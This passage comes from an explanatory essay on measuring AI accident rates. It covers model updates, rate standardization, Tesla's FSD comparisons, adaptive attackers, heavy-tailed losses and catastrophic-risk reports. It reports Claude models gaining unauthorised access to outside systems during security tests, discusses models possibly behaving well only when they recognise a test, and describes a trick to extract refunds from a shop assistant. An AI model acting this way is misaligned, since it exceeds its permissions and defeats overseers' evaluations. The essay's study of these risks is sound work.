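Dependence matters even more when nothing has gone wrong yet. If harm comes mainly from bad updates, the strength of the evidence depends more on the number of updates than on the number of tasks. A company that has released 20 updates without a harmful one can be 95% confident only that fewer than about 14% of its updates are harmful, even if each update handled a billion tasks. This calculation assumes that the next update will resemble the previous ones.

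Trout and colleagues mention several factors that limit the damage. Most companies that build products on these models keep a backup model from another supplier, and each supplier offers several kinds of model that fail in different ways. Fast updates also remove some faults before anyone exploits them. These factors help only if somebody notices the fault, and a flattering chatbot may get fewer complaints than a blunt one.

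### Keeping evidence useful after a change

The simplest remedy is to stop the model from changing. Abraham and Bucknall found that five of nine AI companies document a way to request a fixed version, but none gave outsiders a way to check that the model it was running was the one it had tested. Replicate, which hosts other developers' models, does offer such a check by labelling each version with a code calculated from its contents. A business can also keep an open-weight model on its own computers for as long as it likes. But a fixed version keeps its faults, and the documents, tools and users around it can still change.

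When a change is unavoidable, a business can test the new version before adopting it. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) proposes automatic checks that block an update if it falls below set standards. *RADE* (2026) recommends testing with both a permanent set of past requests and a fresh set that reflects new kinds of use. It suggests measuring the share of requests where the old and new versions choose different types of outcome, such as answering, declining or passing the case to a person. This measure would miss a change from 5 ml to 50 ml in a child's dose, because both versions would have given an answer. *RADE* therefore says testers should also score whether the answers are correct.

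Some answers will differ between test runs even if the model has not changed. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* cites tests of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in which the same version gave a different answer 2.8% and 7.0% of the time when asked again. Testers should run the old version twice to find out how much variation to expect.

A retest of ordinary size also can't show that a new version still meets a very low limit on harm. Suppose a pharmacy replays 2,000 past requests and the new version answers every one as well as the old version did. By the rule of three, up to 1 in 667 answers could still be worse. If only 1 in 100 of those worse answers hurt somebody, the new version would add one harm per 66,700 requests, which is above a limit of 1 in 100,000.

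The analyst can also carry over the old evidence at a discount. Suppose the old version completed 300,000 clean tasks and the new one has completed 30,000. If the analyst counts each old task as a tenth of a new one, the total is 60,000 and the limit is 1 in 20,000. Counting the old tasks in full would give 1 in 110,000, and ignoring them would give 1 in 10,000. The limit depends mostly on the discount, which the analyst has to choose.

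*Expert Elicitation for Reliable System Design* (2007) warns that treating data from an old system as if they came from the new one makes the result look more certain than it is. It recommends asking experts how much the change is likely to affect reliability. If the old limit was 1 in 100,000, and experts are 95% sure that the new version is at most five times as risky, the new limit is 1 in 20,000. Since either judgement could be wrong, the combined confidence may be as low as 90%. The paper notes that uncertainty about the change often outweighs the information in the old data, as in this example.

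Moving a system to a new setting raises the same problem. Engineers use the term "proven-in-use" for the argument that a good record elsewhere is enough. *Basic requirements for proven-in-use arguments* (Schäbe and Braband, 2015) notes that the simple statistical models behind many such arguments lead to very restrictive requirements. Ladkin's version requires the old and new inputs to have the same distribution, so a pharmacy chain could not simply transfer its assistant's record to a children's hospital.

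Companies can also report a separate rate for each version, which avoids mixing different systems but leaves less evidence about each. Suppose ten versions each complete 30,000 tasks, and one version causes three harms while the others cause none. The pooled rate is 1 in 100,000, but the rate for that version is 1 in 10,000. As with Waymo's cars, the pooled rate is suitable for judging the overall record, but someone about to install the next version needs to know that one of the previous ten caused all the harm.

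### Whether fast change rules out a rate

The lowest limit that a deployment can show from its own clean record is roughly

3 ÷ (tasks per day × days without an important change)

A few days of use are enough to measure the rate of a common error. If a hospital's AI scribe writes 500 notes a day and reviewers find failures in about 31% of them, one day's notes give the rate to within about 4 percentage points. The hospital could measure the rate again after every update if it had enough reviewers.

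In practice, fast change makes it impossible to measure the rate of rare harms in a small deployment. With 500 tasks a day and one important change every two months, the pharmacy can't show that its accident rate is below about 1 in 10,000, however careful its records are. The assistant will have changed before the pharmacy can tell whether the rate was 1 in 20,000 or 1 in 2 million.

Sharing data can make up for some of the missing time. A hundred pharmacies that used the same version with the same instructions would reach 300,000 tasks in six days, and could spend the following weeks finding out whether any patients came to harm. Their customers would have to be similar for the combined rate to apply to each pharmacy. The pharmacies would also share the model's faults. If one bad update caused 20 poisonings, they should count all 20 in the accident rate but treat them as one fault when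 calculating the uncertainty.

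## Combining rates and comparing them

A company that knows the accident rate for each kind of task may want to combine the rates into one figure and follow it from year to year. Suppose an AI service handles 100 million tasks a year, some of them chats and the rest jobs for agents:

| | Chat tasks | Harms per million chats | Agent tasks | Harms per million agent tasks | Harms per million tasks overall |
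|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year one | 90 million | 1 | 10 million | 20 | 2.9 |
| Year two | 50 million | 0.5 | 50 million | 10 | 5.25 |

In year one, chats cause 90 harms and agents cause 200, for a total of 290. In year two, both kinds of task cause harm at half the previous rate, but total harms rise to 525 because customers have moved to the riskier kind.

The last column gives crude rates, which are all harms divided by all tasks, with no adjustment for the mix of tasks. An insurer that pays for every harm should worry about the rise, but an engineer who took it as evidence that the latest update was dangerous might withdraw one that had halved the risk.

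### Standardizing to a fixed mix

Epidemiologists have the same problem with age. A town with many pensioners has a higher death rate than a university town even if people of the same age are equally healthy in both. The usual remedy is direct standardization. The CDC, the American public health agency, defines an age-adjusted death rate as the rate that would occur if the observed death rates at each age applied to a population with a standard mix of ages.

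For the AI service, the analyst could use year one's mix of tasks as the standard and apply year two's rates to it:

0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 10 = 1.45 harms per million tasks

The standardized rate has fallen from 2.9 to 1.45, which correctly shows that the risk halved. The arithmetic is the same as for an operational profile, except that the shares stay fixed from year to year.

When every rate changes by the same proportion, any fixed mix gives the same percentage change. Otherwise, the choice of mix can determine whether the standardized rate rises or falls. Suppose the chat rate halves to 0.5 but the agent rate rises from 20 to 22. With year one's mix, the standardized rate falls from 2.9 to 2.65. With an even mix, it rises from 10.5 to 11.25. The service has become safer for people who mostly chat and more dangerous for people who use agents half the time.

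This happens with real statistics too. When American health statisticians switched their standard population from 1940's to 2000's, the ratio of Black to white death rates fell from 1.6 to 1.4. It fell only because the newer standard gives more weight to old people, among whom the gap is smaller.

The best mix is usually that of whoever is making the decision. A hospital choosing between two assistants should apply its own mix to both. A regulator following one service over time could use the first year's mix throughout. The analyst should choose the mix before seeing the results and publish the separate rates, so that anyone with a different mix can recalculate the combined rate.

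Standardizing can also magnify the effect of chance. If a small rival service has handled only 10,000 agent tasks and one caused harm, its agent rate is 100 per million. If agent tasks get a 10% weight, that one event adds 10 per million to the rival's standardized rate.

Standardizing also doesn't correct for changes within a category. If customers start giving agents six-hour jobs instead of ten-minute ones, the accident rate for agents may rise even though the agents are no worse at jobs of either length. The analyst would need to split the category by job length.

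### Tasks that did not exist in the base year

Suppose that in year two the company also launches an agent that manages customers' bank accounts. It handles 10 million tasks and causes 40 harms per million, or 400 in all. Nobody used it in year one, so its weight in that year's mix is zero, and the standardized rate stays at 1.45 despite the 400 harms.

The simplest solution is to report the new task on its own line until it has a year of data. After that, the analyst can link the years in a chain, as statisticians do for inflation when new products go on sale. This means comparing years one and two on the tasks they share, and years two and three on all the tasks people did in year two.

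If the banking agent's rate halves in year three and nothing else changes, the rate at year two's mix falls 22%, from 8.4 to 6.6 per million. The first link was a fall of 50%, so an index that starts at 100 goes to 50 and then to 39. But the index never rises to reflect the banking agent's arrival, so the company should publish the total number of harms beside it.

### Adding harms of different severity

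An overall rate may also combine harms of very different kinds. An analyst can give each kind a weight:

severity-weighted rate = (weight₁ × harms₁ + weight₂ × harms₂ + …) ÷ exposure

Leaving out the weights is the same as setting them all to 1. Suppose an online pharmacy tests two versions of its assistant on the same number of tasks. Version A makes 1,000 wrong refunds and causes no deaths. Version B makes 500 wrong refunds and gives one piece of advice that leads to a death. If every harm counts equally, B looks about twice as safe, with 501 harms against 1,000. But B is worse if a death counts for more than 500 wrong refunds.

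An insurer can reasonably add the two because it pays for both from the same account. If a wrong refund costs $40 and a death costs $2 million, version A costs $40,000 and version B about $2 million. Governments make a similar calculation when they decide whether a road barrier is worth building, putting a money value on small reductions in the risk of death.

The weighted sum is indefensible as a measure of whether the assistant is safe enough for patients. At the insurer's prices, preventing 50,000 wrong refunds would offset one death. The pharmacy can repay a customer, but it can't compensate the person who died, and the benefit of correct refunds goes to other people. Deaths need their own rate and limit. Weighting is easier to defend among harms of one kind, such as refund errors of $10 and $500.

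Failure rates need to be separated in the same way. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues point out that a reliable system can be unsafe if its rare failures are catastrophic, and that a system that fails often can still be safe if its failures are always harmless.

### Choosing what to compare with

A rate of 3 poisonings per million questions about children's doses means little until somebody knows the alternative. Here are some invented figures:

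| Where the parent gets the dose | Poisonings per million questions |
|---|---|
| The assistant | 3 |
| The assistant's previous version | 5 |
| A pharmacist | 1 |
| Nowhere: the parent guesses | 8 |

The assistant is safer than guessing but less safe than asking a pharmacist, so whether it prevents poisonings depends on what parents would otherwise do. If 20% would have asked a pharmacist and the rest would have guessed, there would have been 6.6 poisonings per million without the assistant, and it prevents more than half of them. If 80% would have asked a pharmacist, there would have been only 2.4, and the assistant increases the number. It makes no difference to the total if about 71% would have asked a pharmacist. Its effect could therefore differ between midday and two in the morning, when fewer parents may be able to reach one.

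For some tasks, the alternative is to leave the task undone. Leaving a fantasy novel unwritten does little harm, but a patient who can't renew a blood pressure prescription may have a stroke.

Comparing a new version's accident rate with an earlier version's can mislead, even when the users and the task seem to be the same. People who find the new version better may trust it with harder questions, which raises its rate. A company can avoid this problem by running both versions in the same weeks and assigning requests to them at random.

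Without random assignment, users' choices can reverse a comparison. Suppose a law firm lets its solicitors decide which contracts to give to an AI, and they mostly hand over the simple ones:

| | Simple contracts with an error | Complex contracts with an error | All contracts with an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 18 of 900 (2%) | 20 of 100 (20%) | 38 of 1,000 (3.8%) |
| Solicitors | 1 of 100 (1%) | 90 of 900 (10%) | 91 of 1,000 (9.1%) |

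The AI is twice as likely as a solicitor to make a mistake on either kind of contract, but its overall error rate is less than half theirs. Standardizing both rates to an even mix of the two kinds gives 11% for the AI and 5.5% for the solicitors. This correction is possible only because the firm recorded which contracts were complex.

### Tesla's mileage comparisons

Tesla has the same problem on a much larger scale. Its Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, steers, accelerates and brakes, but the driver must watch the road and take over when necessary. In 2025 Tesla's finance chief said that a car using FSD was 10 times safer. *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), a newsletter critical of Tesla, reports that by November 2026 the company was claiming nine times fewer major collisions than human drivers.

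Reuters (2026) found that the tenfold claim compared different events. Tesla counted crashes only if an airbag went off, but the national figure covered every crash in which a vehicle was towed away. Many of those are too mild to set off an airbag. Marco Benedetti, a University of Michigan researcher, repeated the calculation for Reuters using only airbag crashes for both figures, and Tesla's advantage fell from tenfold to about threefold. Tesla was still using the mismatched comparison in May 2026.

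The comparison group matters as much as the event. Tesla's figures from February 2026, in Drive Tesla Canada's *Tesla Releases New FSD Safety Stats After Crossing 8.2 Billion Miles Driven*, give 830 major collisions in about 4.4 billion miles with FSD in North America, or one every 5.3 million miles. Tesla publishes three baselines for that figure:

| Comparison group | Miles per major collision | FSD's apparent advantage |
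|---|---|---|
| Average US driver | 660,000 | 8.0 times |
| Teslas without active safety features, driven manually | 855,000 | 6.2 times |
| Teslas with active safety features, driven manually | 2.2 million | 2.4 times |

Active safety features include automatic emergency braking. Reuters reports that the average Tesla is 4.1 years old and the average American vehicle 12.8, so the first row largely compares new cars with old ones. The last row is closest to the choice a Tesla owner faces, whether to turn FSD on. IT之家's *特斯拉公布欧洲FSD最新安全数据* (2026) reports figures from July 2026 that show nearly the same advantage, with 5.5 million miles per major collision against 2.2 million.

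Even that comparison mixes different roads. Tesla's *Article 39* dashboard, which the company prepared for European regulators, splits its North American data by type of road. These are the figures for January to October 2025:

| Type of road | Share of FSD miles | Share of manual miles | FSD: major collisions per million miles | Manual: major collisions per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highway | 63% | 46% | 0.12 | 0.21 |
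| Arterial | 11% | 10% | 0.14 | 0.46 |
| Urban collector | 22% | 33% | 0.38 | 0.76 |
| Local access | 4% | 11% | 0.60 | 1.00 |
| All roads, crude | | | 0.20 | 0.51 |
| All roads, at the manual mix | | | 0.26 | 0.51 |

The manual column covers Teslas with active safety features. FSD has the lower rate on every type of road, but drivers use it more on highways, where major collisions are rarest. The crude manual rate is 2.5 times the FSD rate. Standardizing to the manual mix of roads reduces the ratio to 1.9.

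The remaining advantage may still come partly from easy miles. Tesla acknowledges that it can't adjust these figures for weather, traffic, time of day or the difficulty of the situation, all of which may affect when drivers choose FSD. In *New Tesla FSD safety data*, Koopman, an engineering professor at Carnegie Mellon University, cites reports that FSD turns itself off in sun glare, which is dangerous for human drivers too. Suppose a tenth of the miles on every road carry ten times the risk of the others, and drivers always drive those miles themselves. Manual driving with the normal share of hard miles would then be 1.9 times as dangerous as the easy miles alone (0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 10), and FSD could show all of its remaining advantage without preventing any crashes. These numbers are invented, and nobody outside Tesla has the data to replace them. Koopman concludes that a fair comparison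 might or might not show FSD to be more dangerous than manual driving.

The rule for assigning crashes to FSD adds more doubt. Tesla counts a crash against FSD if the system was on within five seconds of the impact, while federal reporting rules use 30 seconds. If the longer window moved 50 crashes from manual driving to FSD, FSD's total of 382 would rise by 13%, and the manual total of 12,668 would hardly change. Tesla's automatic records also miss some crashes that destroy the car's communications equipment. This affects both FSD and manually driven Teslas, so it distorts their comparison with the national average more than their comparison with each other.

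Tesla's data also show a real shift in the mix of roads. From 2024 to 2025, FSD's crude rate of major collisions fell by 20%, while the highway share of its miles fell from 68% to 63%. With 2024's mix of roads, the rate would have fallen by 26%, so the crude rate understated the improvement. Motorhead reports that the shift has continued, with non-highway roads rising from 36% of FSD miles in Tesla's November 2025 report to 42% in its October 2026 report. At 2025 collision rates, that alone would raise the crude rate by about 7%. Motorhead argues that FSD has become less safe, citing crashes that grew faster than miles, but showing that the software got worse would require a separate rate for each type of road.

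The European samples are much smaller. IT之家 reports that Tesla claimed in July that its system was 5.2 times as safe as manual driving overall, 8.5 times on highways and 2.8 times elsewhere. The last figure is based on six collisions, so allowing for chance, the true advantage could be anywhere from about 1.3 to 7.6 times. *Tesla opens its FSD Supervised evidence dashboard* (Alvarez, 2026) gives a later overall figure of 4.1.

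Tesla's critics have made mismatched comparisons too. Fortune (2026) compared 14 crashes of Tesla's robotaxis in about 800,000 miles, or one every 57,000 miles, with Tesla's benchmark of one minor collision every 229,000 miles for human drivers, a fourfold difference. But crash reports for automated vehicles include very slight contacts, and Teoh and colleagues judged only 22% of the incidents they reviewed worth reporting to the police. If the same share held for Tesla's 14 crashes, about three would remain, or one every 260,000 miles, which is close to the benchmark. Three crashes are too few to show that the robotaxis are as safe as human drivers, but Fortune's comparison doesn't show that they are four times as dangerous either.

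### A checklist for reading a published rate

In a June 2026 letter to NHTSA (Senator Markey's office, 2026), two senators asked the agency to make companies disclose their mileage, the types of road and the method behind any safety claim they make publicly. NHTSA had described its crash reports as an early warning of defects, and the reports were not designed for comparing companies.

Lin and colleagues argue that this is a general problem. Data that a company or regulator collects for one purpose can be accurate and still not support a different claim. They propose an "evaluation contract", a written statement of the assumptions that connect the data to the claim. The contract starts with the decision someone has to make, then sets out what evidence would support it. They list five kinds of mismatch between the data and the claim: construct, exposure, domain, capture and governance.

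The table turns these into questions and applies them to Tesla's claim that FSD is many times safer than the average driver. The first row comes from their advice to begin with the claim. The last two rows are additions, because a rate can pass the other tests and still be based on six events or an old version of the system.

| What to check | Question to ask | Tesla's claim |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | What decision is the rate meant to support? | Buying or using FSD, though the average driver is the wrong baseline for either |
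| Construct | Does the counted event represent the harm in the claim? | Airbag crashes against towed vehicles; no separate figure for deaths |
| Exposure | Does each unit carry a similar chance of harm in both groups? | No: FSD's miles are more often on highways |
| Domain | Where and for whom does the result hold? | Roads and conditions in which Tesla owners choose FSD |
| Capture | Who or what records an event, and what do the records miss? | Car's own sensors; five-second window; some severe crashes lost |
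| Governance | Who holds the data and chose the comparison, and can anyone check? | Tesla; it withholds crash details from the public |
| Uncertainty | How many events is the rate based on? | 830 in North America; six off the highway in Europe |
| Version | Which version does it describe, and is that still in use? | Several years of software releases pooled together |

Waymo's comparison with human drivers does better on most rows, mainly because it matches crash types and locations and because outside researchers have checked part of it.

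The same checks apply to a chatbot. If a company advertises that its assistant makes fewer dosing errors than doctors, a reader should ask whether the doctors answered the same questions, who marked the answers, and whether the company counted conversations in which the assistant declined to answer.

Lin and colleagues present the contract as a concept and haven't tested it. They drew it from self-driving cars, so it may need changes for other kinds of AI. They also advise companies to plan the measurement before launch, because some information can't be recovered later. For example, an AI company that didn't record in year one which tasks were chats and which were agent jobs can't standardize its rate in year two.

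## Harms that a rate does not capture

Some harms don't fit an accident rate even when the records are good. Attackers look for whatever works, so the risk changes as they learn. A catastrophe may happen once or not at all, which leaves too few events to average. When someone slowly loses a skill by relying on AI, no single event can be dated and counted as an accident.

### Attackers adapt and hide their failures

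A rate predicts future harm only if each unit of exposure keeps roughly the same chance of harm. That is a fair assumption for wet roads, which don't become more slippery when carmakers fit better tyres, but not for attackers, who respond to better defences. Suppose people try to trick a shop's AI assistant into granting refunds, and 1 attempt in 1,000 works. If the successful customer posts the wording online, hundreds of others may copy it and most of them may succeed, so the earlier rate, though correct, would not predict how often later attempts work.

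The exposure is also hard to count, because attackers don't report their failures. Mengesha and colleagues found a sign of this in Verizon's reports on data breaches. Among recorded security incidents at large financial firms, 87% were successful breaches in one year and 96% in the next. Attackers are unlikely to succeed that often, so the firms probably dealt with failed attacks themselves and called in outside investigators only after a breach. Mengesha and colleagues therefore classed the trend in AI-enabled attacks on these firms as "unclassifiable".

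They reached the same conclusion about investment scams that use deepfakes, where even the number of victims is unclear. The FBI received about 48,000 complaints of investment fraud in 2024 and 73,000 in 2025. Only about 4,400 of the 2025 complaints mentioned AI, but 62,000 concerned a type of cryptocurrency fraud that the FBI associates with AI-generated media. Most victims probably never complain. Older surveys suggest that about 5% of fraud victims contact a government body or a consumer organisation, so the true totals could be about 20 times as high.

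As with voice scams, nobody knows how many people the criminals approached. Dividing the complaints by the 249 million American adults who use the internet gives 193 per million in 2024 and 293 in 2025. The number of adults online barely changed, so the increase in this rate reflects only the rise in complaints. Mengesha and colleagues suspect that attempts grew faster than losses, which would mean each attempt became less likely to work, but they didn't think the evidence was good enough to say so formally.

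A company can learn more about misuse by paying testers to attack its system. If skilled testers need 200 hours to get past a safeguard that used to take them two, the safeguard has improved, regardless of what criminals are doing at the time. The test measures how much effort an attack takes, but not how often people will attempt one.

### When one loss outweighs the rest

By the rule of three, a clean record over any amount of use is still consistent with an average of three events in the same amount of future use. That may be tolerable for wrong refunds, but not for an event that could kill thousands of people. The record is even weaker evidence of safety if it comes from older models that couldn't cause such an event.

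A count near zero also depends on how thoroughly people have looked. In July 2026, after searching about 141,000 transcripts, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' computer systems during security tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the search had missed some transcripts, which contained a fourth incident. So the company widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts, and found no other incidents of similar or worse severity.

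Four incidents in 481 million transcripts is a rate of one in 120 million. The rate is one in 2.3 million if we count only the 9.2 million transcripts that showed any sign of internet access, without which a model could hardly have reached an outside system. Neither rate is much use for predicting future incidents, because all four happened in tests built by the same partner, where a mistake in the set-up had connected the models to the internet. Correcting that mistake could prevent a repeat, but it would not rule out a worse incident caused by a different mistake.

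Even a well-measured accident rate can move in the opposite direction from the expected loss, which is each possible loss multiplied by its probability and added up. Here is an invented service that handles 10 million tasks a year, with ordinary accidents that cost $1,000 each:

| | Year one | Year two |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary accidents per million tasks | 100 | 50 |
| Cost of ordinary accidents | $1 million | $0.5 million |
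| Chance of a catastrophe during the year | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Cost of a catastrophe | $100 million | $1 billion |
| Expected cost of catastrophe | $0.1 million | $1 million |
| Total expected loss | $1.1 million | $1.5 million |

The accident rate halves, but the expected loss rises by 36%. There is a 99.8% chance that neither year contains a catastrophe, and if neither does, the company's accounts will show only that its losses fell by half.

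Statisticians say that losses have a heavy tail when very large ones are rare but not rare enough to ignore. In one common model, the chance that a loss exceeds *x* is

*P*(loss > *x*) = (*m* ÷ *x*)^α

where *m* is the smallest loss that counts and a lower α means a heavier tail. Suppose *m* is $1,000. If α is 3, only one loss in 1,000 exceeds $10,000, the average loss is $1,500, and the largest 1% of losses make up about 5% of the total. If α is 1.2, one loss in 16 exceeds $10,000, the average is $6,000, and the largest 1% make up nearly half. A company that halved its accident rate while α fell from 3 to 1.2 would double its expected loss. It would probably also underestimate the new average, because a short record is likely to be missing the largest losses.

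Trout and colleagues think that extreme harms from AI are becoming more likely. They argue that agents' abilities are improving faster than their reliability, so people trust them with work where a failure can do more damage. Their examples range from a chatbot that invented a refund policy in 2022 to lawsuits over deaths in 2025. They also point to Claude Mythos Preview, a model released to selected organisations in 2026 that can find and exploit unknown flaws in every major operating system and browser.

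The court cases are weak evidence on their own, because AI use grew enormously over those years, and the worst of 1,000 accidents is usually worse than the worst of 100 even if the distribution of losses hasn't changed. The argument from abilities is stronger, because a model that can't break into an operating system can't do so by accident or on a criminal's behalf.

### Harm with no date

The numerator of an accident rate counts events that each happen at a particular time, so the rate can miss harm that builds up gradually. Suppose a young solicitor uses an assistant to summarise every contract for three years and slowly loses the ability to spot a missing clause. No single summary caused that loss, and an analyst who checked all 2,000 might find every one correct and record no harm.

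When harm is spread across many people, each person's share may be too small for anyone to report. Mengesha and colleagues give the example of a credit-scoring model that penalises people in certain postcodes. No victim can afford to sue, no journalist covers it, and the lender eventually replaces the model without anyone having identified the pattern.

Incident databases are especially likely to miss such cases. Mengesha and colleagues list six conditions for a harm to appear in one: somebody must be able to detect it, recognise AI as the cause, record it and report it, and the report must then be found and judged to be in scope. Suppose, for illustration, that a dramatic harm has a 90% chance of meeting each condition in turn and a slow harm has a 50% chance. The database would then include 53% of the dramatic harms and fewer than 2% of the slow ones, so two equally common harms would seem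 to differ in frequency by a factor of 34.

When a condition has no clear beginning, epidemiologists often measure its prevalence, the share of people who have it at a given time. OpenAI's estimate of how many weekly users show signs of emotional attachment to ChatGPT is a prevalence figure. Mengesha and colleagues recommend surveys and company data for harms too diffuse or private to report. One survey they cite found that 52% of American teenagers regularly used AI companions in spring 2025, and that 12% used them for emotional support. But the survey measured use rather than harm, and many of those teenagers may have benefited.

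To measure lost skills, a law firm could test its solicitors without AI today and again in three years, and compare heavy users of AI with light ones. This would produce a difference in test scores instead of a number of accidents. The firm would also have to decide whether the difference matters, because a solicitor who reads contracts less well unaided may do better work with the assistant, and the loss might hurt clients only when the assistant fails. The firm would need to start while some solicitors still use AI lightly, because otherwise it would have no comparison group.

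### Scenarios and expert estimates

Insurers use both past claims and simulations to estimate hurricane losses. They simulate storms, including some worse than any on record, and calculate the damage to the buildings they insure. Trout and colleagues want similar models for AI, covering events such as a failure at one supplier that affects thousands of businesses at once.

A simple scenario might assume that a faulty update reaches 3,000 businesses and that a tenth of them lose $1 million each, for a total of $300 million. If the chance of such an update is 1 in 100 a year, the expected loss is $3 million a year. The scenario shows an insurer how much money it would need if the update happened, which an accident rate can't do. But every number in it is an assumption, and there may be indirect losses too. Trout and colleagues say that $100 billion of direct damage could cost the economy several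 trillion if it set off a slowdown.

The probability often has to come from experts, whose estimates are hard to check for events that have never happened because nobody has a record of being right about them. Cotra (2026) says in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that it is hard to put a confident limit on the risk of losing control of AI even a few months ahead, because nobody knows how suddenly AI might start to improve itself.

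### A risk judged low without a rate

AI companies have begun to publish arguments about catastrophic risk that resemble safety cases. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) judged the risk from misaligned models, which act against their developer's intentions, to be "very low, but not fully negligible". Anthropic raised its rating for misalignment from "very low" to "low" in August 2026, according to a blog post, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

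Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) sets out its argument in eight numbered claims. These include that the company's models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, that severe misalignment running through a model's behaviour is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that safeguards would probably limit the harm from less pervasive kinds. Four kinds of evidence support the claim about unnoticed misalignment: experience with earlier models, experiments in which the company deliberately trained models badly, a review of how it trained the current ones, and tests of their behaviour. Anthropic judges such misalignment "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely" on each kind of evidence, and "very unlikely" overall.

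Combining the evidence in this way makes sense only if no single problem could undermine all of it. One such problem may be that models behave well when they recognise a test. Anthropic lists this among the report's limitations and says it may be more common than the company believes.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes of METR assessed this argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). Their best guess was that the risk from Anthropic's models had indeed been low as of July, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and much less because of safeguards or alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version also made them think its monitoring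 was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

The review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it made no redactions, and METR says it changed none of its conclusions.

A judgement that rests on limited capabilities can expire quickly. Suppose an assessor breaks the risk down like this:

*P*(catastrophe) = *P*(model is capable of it) × *P*(it tries) × *P*(safeguards fail)

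Multiplying invented probabilities of 2%, 10% and 25% gives a risk of 0.05%. If the next model's chance of being capable enough is 40% instead of 2%, and nothing else changes, the risk is 1%, or 20 times as high. Nobody could predict that increase from the earlier model's clean record.

The assessor also needs tests hard enough to show what a model can't do. In June, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5, one of the models in Anthropic's report, on 38 of its hardest software tasks. The model solved some that no public model had solved in METR's earlier tests, and METR couldn't set an upper limit on the model's abilities from those tasks alone. METR still thought Mythos 5 probably couldn't fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, partly because the model sometimes misread detailed instructions and chose poor measures of success.

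METR had much more access for a later review, which covered the risk that AI could automate research and development. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that the catastrophic risk had been low in July, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. METR's earlier *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* had found that the company's previous report, from February, did not adequately support its conclusion that this risk was very low.

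Cotra, who works at METR, considers AI companies' safety claims too vague to verify or disprove, and says there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI might try to undermine human control. Cotra wants outside investigators to produce more evidence and publish as much of it as they can, so that other scientists can judge it. This evidence would help clarify a word like "low", which ranks a risk but could mean 1 in 100 or 1 in 100,000.

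### What aviation does about catastrophe

Aviation has never relied on accident rates alone. Because testing can't show that a flight-control system is reliable enough, engineers also analyse its design. If three separate channels each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing in an hour, and they fail independently, the chance that all three fail in the same hour is 1 in a billion. Engineers then look for anything that could disable all three together, such as a shared power supply. Aviation bodies usually leave sabotage and attacks on aircraft out of accident rates and treat them as security matters.

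People accept IATA's accident rate even though it doesn't cover these dangers, and they can accept ordinary accident rates for AI for the same reason. A pharmacy can measure how often its AI assistant's advice leads to a wrong dose, and act on the result, without knowing whether the underlying model could help somebody attack a power grid.

The comparison with aircraft is less reassuring about the power grid. Aircraft engineers know a great deal about how their components fail and can design channels to be independent, but AI developers have no equally reliable analysis for a language model. The pharmacy's record of a million correct answers about paracetamol doesn't provide one, so the model's maker shouldn't offer that record as evidence that the model is safe to release.
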